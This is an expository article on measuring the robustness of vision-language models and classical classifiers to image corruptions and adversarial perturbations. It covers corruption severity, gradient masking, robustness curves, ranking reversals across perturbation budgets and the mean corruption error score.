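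Some evidence suggests that most of glass blur's harm comes from scrambling pixels. Plain Gaussian blur at low severity has a radius of 0.5 pixels. It isn't among the five most harmful low-severity corruptions for any of the nine models on MMBench, so it can't have lowered any model's score by more than 2.8 points. Glass blur with σ = 0.5 lowered scores by between 5.6 and 10.8 points, and blurring twice instead of once seems unlikely to account for the gap. Saxena and colleagues suggest that rearranging pixels within a patch disrupts the vision transformers inside these models, which is consistent with scrambling being the main cause.

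The most likely explanation is that the three levels mix two kinds of damage, and the more harmful kind gets weaker as the severity label increases. The result is still useful for identifying which images these models fail on. It doesn't yet establish a non-monotonic effect, where a larger perturbation does less harm, because that requires measuring perturbation size in a stated norm. A simple check would be to measure the L2 distance between the original and blurred images at each level.

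### Darker or brighter, upside down or mirrored

*VLM-RobustBench* treats darkening and brightening as separate corruptions, which avoids the change of direction in ImageNet-C's saturation scale. Darkening multiplies brightness by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and brightening multiplies it by 1.3, 1.7 and 2.5.

At a factor of 0.1, darkening produces a perturbation with 90 per cent of the image's L2 norm, yet Saxena and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of only 1.6 points on MMBench. Low-severity glass blur barely changes how the image looks but lowers accuracy by about 8 points. The darkening figure is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL family, but its counts of changed answers show that only 3.1 per cent of those models' answers went from right to wrong. The drop can't be larger than that share, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

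The evidence on brightening is thin and shows no clear difference from darkening. On MMMU-Pro, brightening at mid severity lowered Molmo2-4B's score by 1.9 points, and so did darkening at high severity. At low severity, darkening lowered Gemma 3's score by 3.7 points and brightening lowered it by at most 3.4. All these differences are well within sampling error.

Darkening and brightening with the same severity label can also change an image by different amounts. A light grey pixel of value 0.8 changes by 0.72 at the strongest darkening but by only 0.2 at the strongest brightening, because it can't go above 1. A dark pixel of value 0.2 changes by 0.18 when darkened and 0.3 when brightened, so whether darkening or brightening is the larger perturbation depends on the picture.

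Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions caused. Mirroring images left to right reduced scores by 6.9 points. On MMMU-Pro, the drops were 4.2 and 3.6 points respectively, a difference too small to distinguish with 532 questions.

Both flips rearrange pixels without changing their values, but one can alter an image more than the other. A landscape with sky above and grass below changes far more when turned upside down than when mirrored, and mirroring a symmetrical face changes almost nothing. Flips can also change the correct answer, as with the 6 that becomes a 9. If a question asks what is to the left of the cup, mirroring the image changes the correct answer, but the evaluation keeps the old one, so some answers marked wrong may be correct. The MMBench gap between the flips probably reflects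 a real effect of direction on these models, but it also includes the effects of perturbation size and changed answers.

### The visual quality paradox

Some models score higher on damaged images than on clean ones. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this the visual-quality paradox. They applied five corruptions to the images in several tests, including MathVista, which poses mathematical questions about figures and pictures:

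| MathVista score | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 23.3 | 26.5 | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2 | 29.8 | 57.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.4 | 25.2 | 56.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.4 | 25.7 | 56.5 |
| Snow | 24.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Fog | 24.8 | 30.7 | 61.6 |

The older LLaVA model became more accurate under all five corruptions, and the newer one under three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the strongest of the three models, did not improve under any corruption, and its accuracy was unchanged under fog.

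Most evaluations use a 1,000-question portion of MathVista, and scores given to one decimal place are consistent with that. With 1,000 questions, if a fifth of the answers change, the standard error of a difference is 1.4 points. None of LLaVA-v1.5's five gains is much larger than that. The gains are also weaker evidence together than they seem, because all five are measured against the same clean score. If that score was low by chance, all five results would look like improvements.

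LLaVA-v1.6's gain of 4.2 points under fog is harder to dismiss as chance. If fog changes a fifth of the answers, the gain is three standard errors and would remain significant after correcting for the ten comparisons between the two LLaVA models. If fog changes a quarter of them, the gain would fall just short of significance after that correction.

*VLM-RobustBench* covers more models and corruptions, and the accuracy gains it reports are tiny. On MMBench, mild darkening and weak Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two more correct answers per model. Small colour shifts, weak blur and speckle noise had similar effects on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues report that all these average gains are below half a point and draw no strong conclusions from them.

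Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the models Saxena and colleagues tested, scored higher on MMMU-Pro than it did with clean images in 99 of the 133 settings. But its average gain was only about half a point, or two to three questions, and all 133 comparisons use the same clean score. The researchers suggest that the model hardly uses the images on MMMU-Pro, which is plausible because removing them lowers its score by only 7.1 points. If so, a clean score that was slightly low by chance would be enough to produce the 99 gains.

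Xing, Guo and colleagues explain the paradox through attention, a measure of which parts of the image the model draws on. Corruption generally concentrated LLaVA-v1.5's attention on fewer regions, and stronger corruption concentrated it more. They think this may help the model focus on what matters. However, they measured attention on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The same model's accuracy on the questions with images rose slightly under noise and blur but fell by more than a point under snow and fog, so more concentrated attention evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. Stochastic resonance isn't a good explanation either, because fog helped both LLaVA models more than noise did.

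The paradox also disappears when the answer depends on fine detail. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, all three models lost accuracy under every corruption. Defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 77.9 to 54.2.

The evaluation itself may also be faulty. After Xing, Guo and colleagues cleaned the corrupted images with restoration software, LLaVA-v1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on one test for all five corruptions, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions for all five. A zero on multiple-choice questions looks more like an error in reading the model's answers than an effect of the images. The scores without restoration show nothing as odd, but the fog result would be worth repeating independently.

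### Answers that were right and answers that were wrong

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which first appeared in November 2025, separates answers that were initially right from those that were initially wrong. Sui, Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severity levels. Pooled over everything, the answers divided as follows:

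| Answer on the clean image | Still the same | Changed by corruption | Share of that group that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39.91% | 12.04% became wrong | 23.2% |
| Wrong | 43.23% | 4.82% became right | 10.0% |

These rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce because Sui and colleagues deliberately kept questions on which three small models changed their answers as severity varied. The table therefore shows how such answers behave but not how common they are.

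One study of corruption severity used a score that compares a model's confidence with whether its answer is right. The score rises when the model becomes surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. By this measure, stronger corruption lowered the score more for right answers but also raised it more for wrong ones.

The improvements in this score seem to come mainly from corrected answers, though a model could also improve it by losing confidence in its wrong answers. Averaged over all severities, the answers that became right gained 0.46 on the score, while those that stayed wrong lost 0.02. The counts in *VLM-RobustBench* show the same pattern in accuracy. From low to high severity on MMBench, corrections rose from 1.05 to 1.78 per cent of answers, and new errors rose from 1.79 to 6.33 per cent.

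Sui and colleagues interpret the corrections as instability rather than robustness, and guessing would have this effect. A model that can no longer make out the image has to guess, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A corruption that turns more answers into guesses therefore corrects more wrong answers by chance.

This may explain much of the paradox. If a model starts with accuracy a, and corruption changes its answers at the pooled rates, its accuracy changes by

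0.100(1 − a) − 0.232a.

The change in accuracy under corruption is zero at a starting accuracy of about 30 per cent, with weaker models gaining and stronger ones losing. On MathVista, the two LLaVA models started at 23.3 and 26.5 per cent and gained on average, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 61.6 per cent and lost accuracy.

The formula is rough because the rates differ between models and questions. For the strongest of the 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL, it predicts a loss of 12.1 points, close to the measured 11.5. For the weakest, Emu3, it predicts a loss of 1.7 points, but the measured loss was 4.1. None of the 13 gained accuracy on average, but none started below 35 per cent. The formula also can't explain why fog helped LLaVA-v1.6 so much more than blur did.

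Individual answers can recover even when average accuracy keeps falling. All 13 models had some answers that were right on the clean image, wrong at one severity level and right again at a higher one. This is the same sequence as on the disc, although a few lucky guesses could also produce it.

### Calibrating severity by image similarity

Instead of trusting the labels, a benchmark can measure how far each level moves the image. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, did this for ten corruptions, four from ImageNet-C and six that imitate faulty sensors. They measured two kinds of similarity between clean and corrupted images. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 1 is

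−20 log₁₀(root-mean-square change per pixel value).

For images with the same number of pixels, perturbations with equal PSNR have equal L2 norm, and a lower PSNR means a larger perturbation. The other measure, SSIM, compares local structure and is 1 for identical images.

They set the levels of the six sensor corruptions so that similarity fell at every step, aiming for a PSNR near 25 at level 1 and between 12 and 14 at level 5. On ImageNet, similarity also fell at every step for the four older corruptions. This addresses the problem that glass blur may have, at least within each kind of corruption.

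Corruptions at the same severity level are not equally hard for classifiers. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested three classifiers that first score an image for human-readable concepts and then choose a class from those scores. The classifiers were 70 to 75 per cent accurate on clean ImageNet images. At level 5, Gaussian noise lowered their accuracy to between 5 and 9 per cent, while patch masking, which blocks out 30 per cent of the image, lowered it to between 47 and 54 per cent. Patch masking was nevertheless the larger perturbation, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.8 compared with 13.4 for Gaussian noise (lower values mean larger perturbations). Sampling error is negligible with 50,000 test images.

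SSIM ranks this pair correctly, at 0.17 for noise and 0.67 for masking, but it misranks masking and JPEG compression. JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 24.7 and an SSIM of 0.71, so the image is closer to the original than under masking by both measures. Yet compression did more harm, since masking was the mildest of the ten corruptions for all three classifiers. The order of harm also depends on the images. On a set of bird photographs, the mildest corruption was fog for one classifier and a regular grid of missing pixels for the other two.

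## Comparisons between model types and the scores used to make them

Even when a benchmark measures perturbation size correctly, its ranking of models can depend on which size the evaluator picks, because accuracy follows a different curve for each model and the curves can cross. The curves differ partly because of training and partly because of the type of model.

### Linear models and decision trees

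For a given norm, a two-class linear model has the same most harmful direction for every input it assigns to a given class. Suppose the model multiplies two input values by weights of 3 and 4, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the first class when the score is above zero. An input with a score of 10 changes class once a perturbation lowers the score by 10. In the L2 norm, the smallest such perturbation points in the opposite direction to the weights and has size 10/5 = 2. In the L-infinity norm, it lowers both values equally, by 10/7, or about 1.43. In the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, it lowers only the second value, by 10/4 = 2.5. A larger step in any of these directions never undoes the error.

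A decision tree classifies an input by comparing individual input values with fixed thresholds. As an input value increases, the prediction can change only at these thresholds, and it can change back. For example, a tree with a single input x can use two comparisons to predict class A for 2 < x < 5 and class B everywhere else. If an input at x = 1 has true class B, increasing x by up to 1 leaves the prediction correct, increasing it by more than 1 but less than 4 causes an error, and increasing it by 4 or more makes the prediction correct again. Decreasing x never causes an error.

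Random noise has a similar effect. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is Φ(4/σ) − Φ(1/σ):

| σ | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 12% |

A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to perturb the input. This hardly matters for a single tree, because its margin can be found without gradients. The tree divides the input space into boxes, and the margin of a correctly classified input is the distance to the nearest box with a wrong label.

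A random forest takes a vote among many trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Suppose three trees predict A for x between 2 and 5, between 2.4 and 4, and between 3 and 6. The majority predicts A between 2.4 and 5. The share of votes for A rises and falls in smaller steps than with a single tree, but the prediction still goes from B to A and back to B as x increases. Exact margins are much harder to compute for a forest, because its regions are overlaps of boxes from every tree, and the number of possible overlaps multiplies with each added tree.

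### Kernel methods and misleading gradients

A kernel method classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. The score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where training sets the weights αᵢ and the kernel K measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−|x − z|²/2σ²) and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−|x − z|/σ), so both fade with distance.

Suppose a classifier uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and has one training example of class A at x = 2, with weight +1, and two of class B at x = 0 and x = 4, each with weight −1. It predicts class A where its score is positive, between about 1.01 and 2.99. An input at 0 with true class B is therefore misclassified after a shift of +2 but classified correctly after a shift of +4. The tree produces the same sequence, but the kernel score changes smoothly, so an attack can follow its gradient.

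Each prediction requires a comparison with every training example, which is slow for large datasets. A random-feature classifier approximates the kernel with a weighted sum of waves with random frequencies. These frequencies come from a normal distribution for the Gaussian kernel and a Cauchy distribution for the Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution occasionally produces very large values.

A wave of very high frequency can dominate the gradient of a score while barely changing the score itself. For example, the score x + 0.0001 · sin(100,000x) is almost exactly x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at 47 per cent of points, so a gradient attack would often step the wrong way.

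Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's gradient. It picks a random vector Δ of plus and minus ones, computes the loss L at x + αΔ and x − αΔ, and estimates the gradient as

(L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)) / 2α · Δ,

averaged over several random vectors. Applied to the example score with α = 0.001, it gives a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 at every point.

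In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that trained Laplacian random-feature classifiers kept high accuracy under gradient attacks, in one case even at very large perturbation budgets, but lost much of it under SPSA. They attribute this gradient masking to the Cauchy frequencies, and did not find it in Gaussian random-feature classifiers.

Full kernel machines, which don't use random waves, did much better. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, a Laplacian kernel machine and the small convolutional network LeNet both classified about 90 per cent of unperturbed images correctly. Under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 66.3 per cent for the kernel machine and 26.9 per cent for LeNet.

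SPSA did less damage than PGD, but this is limited evidence for Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that these kernel machines don't mask their gradients. Their images have 784 pixels, and they mostly used 16 random vectors per step. If the loss is close to linear, an average of 16 such vectors has a cosine of only about √(16/800), or 0.14, with the true gradient. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the Laplacian kernel machine kept 61.4 per cent accuracy under SPSA at 40/255 but only 13.5 per cent under PGD. Since SPSA missed so many errors that PGD found, it could also miss errors that PGD didn't find. SPSA can therefore reveal masking if it does more damage than a gradient attack, but masking remains possible if it does less.

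### A neural network and a forest under noise

A model that does better than another on clean inputs can do worse on noisy ones. Baláž, Krawczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning entanglement from tomography data*, trained a neural network and several random forests to tell whether two qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are entangled. Two qubits are entangled when describing each one separately can't capture their joint state. Each input consists of 16 measurements of the pair.

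Without noise, the network correctly classified 92.2 per cent of 46,000 test cases, and the best forest, with 1,000 trees, correctly classified 87.9 per cent. Baláž and colleagues then added random noise to one measurement at a time. As the noise grew, the network's accuracy fell faster than the forest's, and on average the forest became more accurate than the network.

They attribute this to the forest's voting. Each tree uses the measurements differently, so an error in one measurement is unlikely to change every tree's output. The network depends more on relationships between measurements, which one bad value can disrupt. The network's threshold may also contribute. The network estimates entanglement on a scale from 0 to 1 and classifies a pair as entangled if the estimate exceeds 0.03, which Baláž and colleagues chose to maximise the network's accuracy. A small error can push an unentangled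 pair's estimate above such a low threshold. A different threshold might work better with noise, as with the perceptron in the stochastic-resonance experiment.

Noise in one measurement is a perturbation along one axis of the input space, so the experiment also compares directions. At the same noise level, the forest was most sensitive to the measurements of how often the qubit pair occupies each of its four basic states, while the network was most sensitive to those that carry information about the phase relations between the qubits. The sensitivities are comparable only within each model, because the forest's measure was its change in accuracy and the network's was its error in the estimated amount of entanglement. When Baláž and colleagues trained both models on the entries of the quantum state's matrix instead of on measurements, the same inputs mattered most for both. The harmful directions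 therefore depend on how the data represent the problem as well as on the type of model.

### Robustness curves and the choice of norm

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing a score at one perturbation size with a curve. Their robustness curve plots 100 per cent minus worst-case accuracy at each perturbation budget ε. This equals the share of inputs with a margin of ε or less, so the curve shows how the margins are distributed. A second curve, the margin curve, counts the inputs whose prediction can change within that budget, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It starts at zero, which separates sensitivity to perturbations from ordinary errors.

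For a linear model, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. In the example with weights 3 and 4, every L-infinity margin is 5/7 of the L2 margin. For a curved boundary, the curve's shape can change too. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, each with an L2 margin of 1. The L2 curve jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at size 1, while the L1 and L-infinity curves rise in several steps.

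The robustness ranking of two linear models can also reverse when the norm changes, because the change rescales each model's accuracy curve by its own factor. Suppose one model uses a single pixel value and another gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a small colour image. If every L2 margin is 0.5 for the first model and 5 for the second, the second is ten times as robust in the L2 norm. In the L-infinity norm, the first model's margins are still 0.5, but the second's are 5/√3,072, or about 0.09.

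### Rankings that reverse with size

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how much a ranking can depend on the chosen budget. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. These are the accuracies under PGD with three L-infinity budgets, all common in the literature at the time:

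| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranked first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. The ranking also depends on the norm. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a network trained for large L2 margins beat the one trained for several norms, but it lost to that network at an L2 budget of 0.1.

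Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve of the papers reported results for a single perturbation budget, and only five examined a wide range of budgets.

A small example shows why no single budget is enough. Two models classify 100 inputs, and the L2 margins are as follows:

- **Model P** gets 90 inputs right, 80 with a margin of 1.5 and 10 with a margin of 3.5.
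- **Model Q** gets 80 inputs right, 20 with a margin of 0.5 and 60 with a margin of 2.5.

| Budget | Worst-case accuracy of P | Worst-case accuracy of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | P |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | P |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | Q |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | P |

Neither model's accuracy ever rises with the budget, but the lead changes twice. Averaging over budgets doesn't resolve the comparison. The area under each accuracy curve, which equals the sum of the positive margins divided by the number of inputs, is nearly the same for both models (1.55 for P and 1.60 for Q), although P leads by 30 points at budget 1 and Q leads by 50 points at budget 2.

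Risse and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur any number of times. For any two lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of perfectly accurate classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. The proof, like the example, places inputs at suitable distances from each classifier's boundary.

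The study of kernel machines contains a recent case. Yadav and colleagues compared LeNet with WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network, under PGD:

| L-infinity budget | FashionMNIST: WideResNet | FashionMNIST: LeNet | KMNIST: WideResNet | KMNIST: LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| 1/255 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| 4/255 | 13.5% | 55.7% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
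| 12/255 | 0.0% | 9.0% | 84.2% | 80.2% |
| 20/255 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 57.6% |

The larger network is more accurate on unperturbed images in both datasets. On FashionMNIST it loses this lead by the time the perturbation reaches 1/255, but on KMNIST it keeps the lead until somewhere between 12/255 and 20/255. In a test at 8/255 alone, the smaller network would therefore score higher on FashionMNIST and the larger one on KMNIST.

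Training for one perturbation budget can also distort the score at that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks changed slope near the budget used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just past that budget, which would improve the score there but might not help against slightly larger perturbations.

The data limit the range of perturbation sizes over which an accuracy curve is useful. In a sample of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two images from different classes that differed by no more than 0.07 in any pixel value. The image halfway between them is within 0.035, or about 9/255, of both, so no classifier can label both signs correctly under every perturbation up to that size. For CIFAR-10, the closest such pair in their sample was 0.27 apart.

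### Curves divided by the error without noise

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use the term "robustness curve" differently. They add Gaussian noise of increasing strength σ, measured relative to the spread of each input feature. For classifiers, they use the Brier score as the error, which is half the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means full confidence in a wrong class for every input. At each σ, they estimate the 95th percentile of this error across noise draws and divide it by the error without noise.

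They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve, to the results. To compare datasets, they remove the height of each fitted curve and calculate an index from how much of the range from σ = 0 to 1 it spends below the others. A higher index is supposed to mean more robustness. The errors at σ = 1 below follow from their fitted curves, with noise on every numeric feature:

| Dataset | Error without noise | Error at σ = 1 | Ratio | Index |
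|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.106 | 0.21 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Breast cancer | 0.020 | 0.11 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.40 | 29 | 0.17 |

The heart-disease network has the smallest ratio, partly because its error was already large before noise was added. Under the strongest noise, the breast-cancer network still has about half the heart-disease network's error. Ranking models by this ratio alone can therefore place a poor model above an accurate one.

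A more serious problem is that the index compares when each curve rises and ignores how high it goes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses. The top score, 0.99, belongs to a network that predicts cancer deaths by year, even though that network's squared error at σ = 1 is about 94 times its error without noise.

The fitted function is also poorly suited to finding non-monotonic effects, because a rising Gompertz curve has no dips and fitting one smooths away any real recovery. Levene and Harris report very close fits on all five datasets, so any dips in their data were probably small.

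### Mean corruption error

Mean corruption error, the ranking score introduced with ImageNet-C, summarizes a model's benchmark results in one number. For each corruption, it divides the sum of the model's error rates at all severity levels by the same sum for a reference model. It then averages the ratios over all corruptions. The reference model scores 100 per cent, and lower scores are better.

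Suppose the reference model's error rates at low, mid and high severity are 40, 50 and 60 per cent. A model whose error rates rise with severity, from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, and a model whose error rates fall, from 30 to 20 to 10 per cent, both score 60/150, or 40 per cent, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, error on MMBench falls as glass blur becomes more severe. Across the three severity levels, the Qwen3-VL models' average error falls from 17.2 to 15.8 to 14.3 per cent, and that of the reference model, Gemma 3, falls from 25.4 to 22.9 to 20.2 per cent. The corruption error divides the sum of the first set by the sum of the second, giving 47.3/68.5, or about 69 per cent. It would be the same if both sets of errors rose with severity instead, through the same values in reverse order.

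Saxena and colleagues also report a second score, mean relative corruption error. It divides each drop in accuracy by the model's visual gain, which is the accuracy it loses when the image is removed altogether, and averages the result over all 133 settings. The two scores produce very different rankings on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Visual gain | Mean corruption error (rank) | Mean relative corruption error (rank) |
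|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0% | 15.1 | 85.0% (1) | 5.2% (5) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7% | 17.0 | 89.0% (2) | 12.1% (7) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0% | 14.2 | 89.1% (3) | 16.5% (8) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.3% | 12.3 | 93.1% (4) | 11.6% (6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2% | 11.4 | 95.0% (5) | 4.7% (3) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 7.1 | 98.9% (6) | −6.8% (1) |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 7.4 | 100.0% (7=) | 1.0% (2) |
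| Molmo2-4B | 31.8% | 12.0 | 100.0% (7=) | 4.9% (4) |
| Gemma 3 | 33.0% | 10.8 | 101.1% (9) | 24.2% (9) |

Mean corruption error mostly follows accuracy on clean images here. The same five models lead on both measures, in nearly the same order. The average drop in accuracy under corruption is less than three points for every model, so clean-image errors account for most of each model's mean corruption error.

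The relative score removes that influence but is unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first because its average drop is about −0.5 points, and dividing by its visual gain of 7.1 points gives −6.8 per cent. Five more correct answers to the 532 questions on the clean images, a difference well within sampling error, would have changed its score to about 5.7 per cent and its rank to fifth.

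The rankings on MMBench agree better, probably because the visual gains there are all above 43 points. Qwen3-VL-30B leads on both scores.

### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison between models should state the norm and whether each result covers every perturbation up to a budget or only perturbations of an exact size. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a rise in accuracy is a real effect or the result of a failed attack. The comparison should also report how many predictions changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The evaluator already has the predictions for each input before and after perturbation, and only needs to save them to get these counts.

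The other useful measurements take more computation. The table gives rough costs for 10,000 images, with 100 steps for each attack and 16 random vectors per SPSA step:

| Measurement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten exact sizes in five directions, with both signs | 1 million predictions |
| PGD at one budget | 1 million gradients |
| PGD at twelve budgets | 12 million gradients |
| SPSA at one budget | 32 million predictions |

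Computing a gradient usually takes a few times as much computation as a prediction, so exact-size curves in several directions take little computation compared with attacks, at least when the directions are random or fixed in advance. Testing both signs doubles the number of predictions but can change the conclusion. For the tree, a perturbation of size 2 always causes an error to the right and never to the left, and averaging the two would hide this difference. Where random directions rarely cause errors, the evaluator can add noise biased towards an attack, as Rossolini did.

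A full worst-case curve takes more computation, which Risse and colleagues name as a limitation for large, modern classifiers. For the small greyscale images in the kernel study, however, attacking one model at all budgets took about half an hour at most. Evaluators can save time by attacking only the inputs that the model still classified correctly under the previous, smaller budget, since the others already count as errors.

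The gradient-free attack takes the most compute, so it makes sense to run it on a subset of inputs at two or three budgets. It is essential for models with flat or misleading gradients, but it has to suit the model. SPSA with a tiny α would fail on a decision tree because both of its test points would usually fall in the same box. A search with larger steps, such as Square, is a better choice there.

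Confidence intervals require no extra predictions, but narrowing them requires more inputs. If perturbation changes a tenth of a model's answers, measuring the drop in accuracy to within one point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,800 inputs, more than four times as many as either sample in *VLM-RobustBench*. When comparing two models, counting the inputs that only one of them gets right usually gives a narrower interval than treating their scores as independent. These intervals account for the choice of test inputs but not for errors that an attack failed to find.

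A single worst-case score still makes sense when an attacker chooses the input. A spammer who can change a message in many ways will use whichever change works, even if a larger change in the same direction would fail or the opposite change would be harmless. Worst-case accuracy at a given budget already accounts for every direction, both signs and all sizes up to that budget. Reporting one score at a budget fixed in advance also leaves less room to pick a favourable size afterwards.

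Comparing models at a single budget works only if that budget reflects a real limit on the attacker. If the limit is 2, model Q is the right choice in the earlier example, and its sharp drop in accuracy at 3 doesn't matter. If the limit is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the models' average worst-case accuracies are close, at 40 per cent for Q and about 37 per cent for P, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of failure would be. An evaluator who can't justify one budget should publish the whole worst-case curve.
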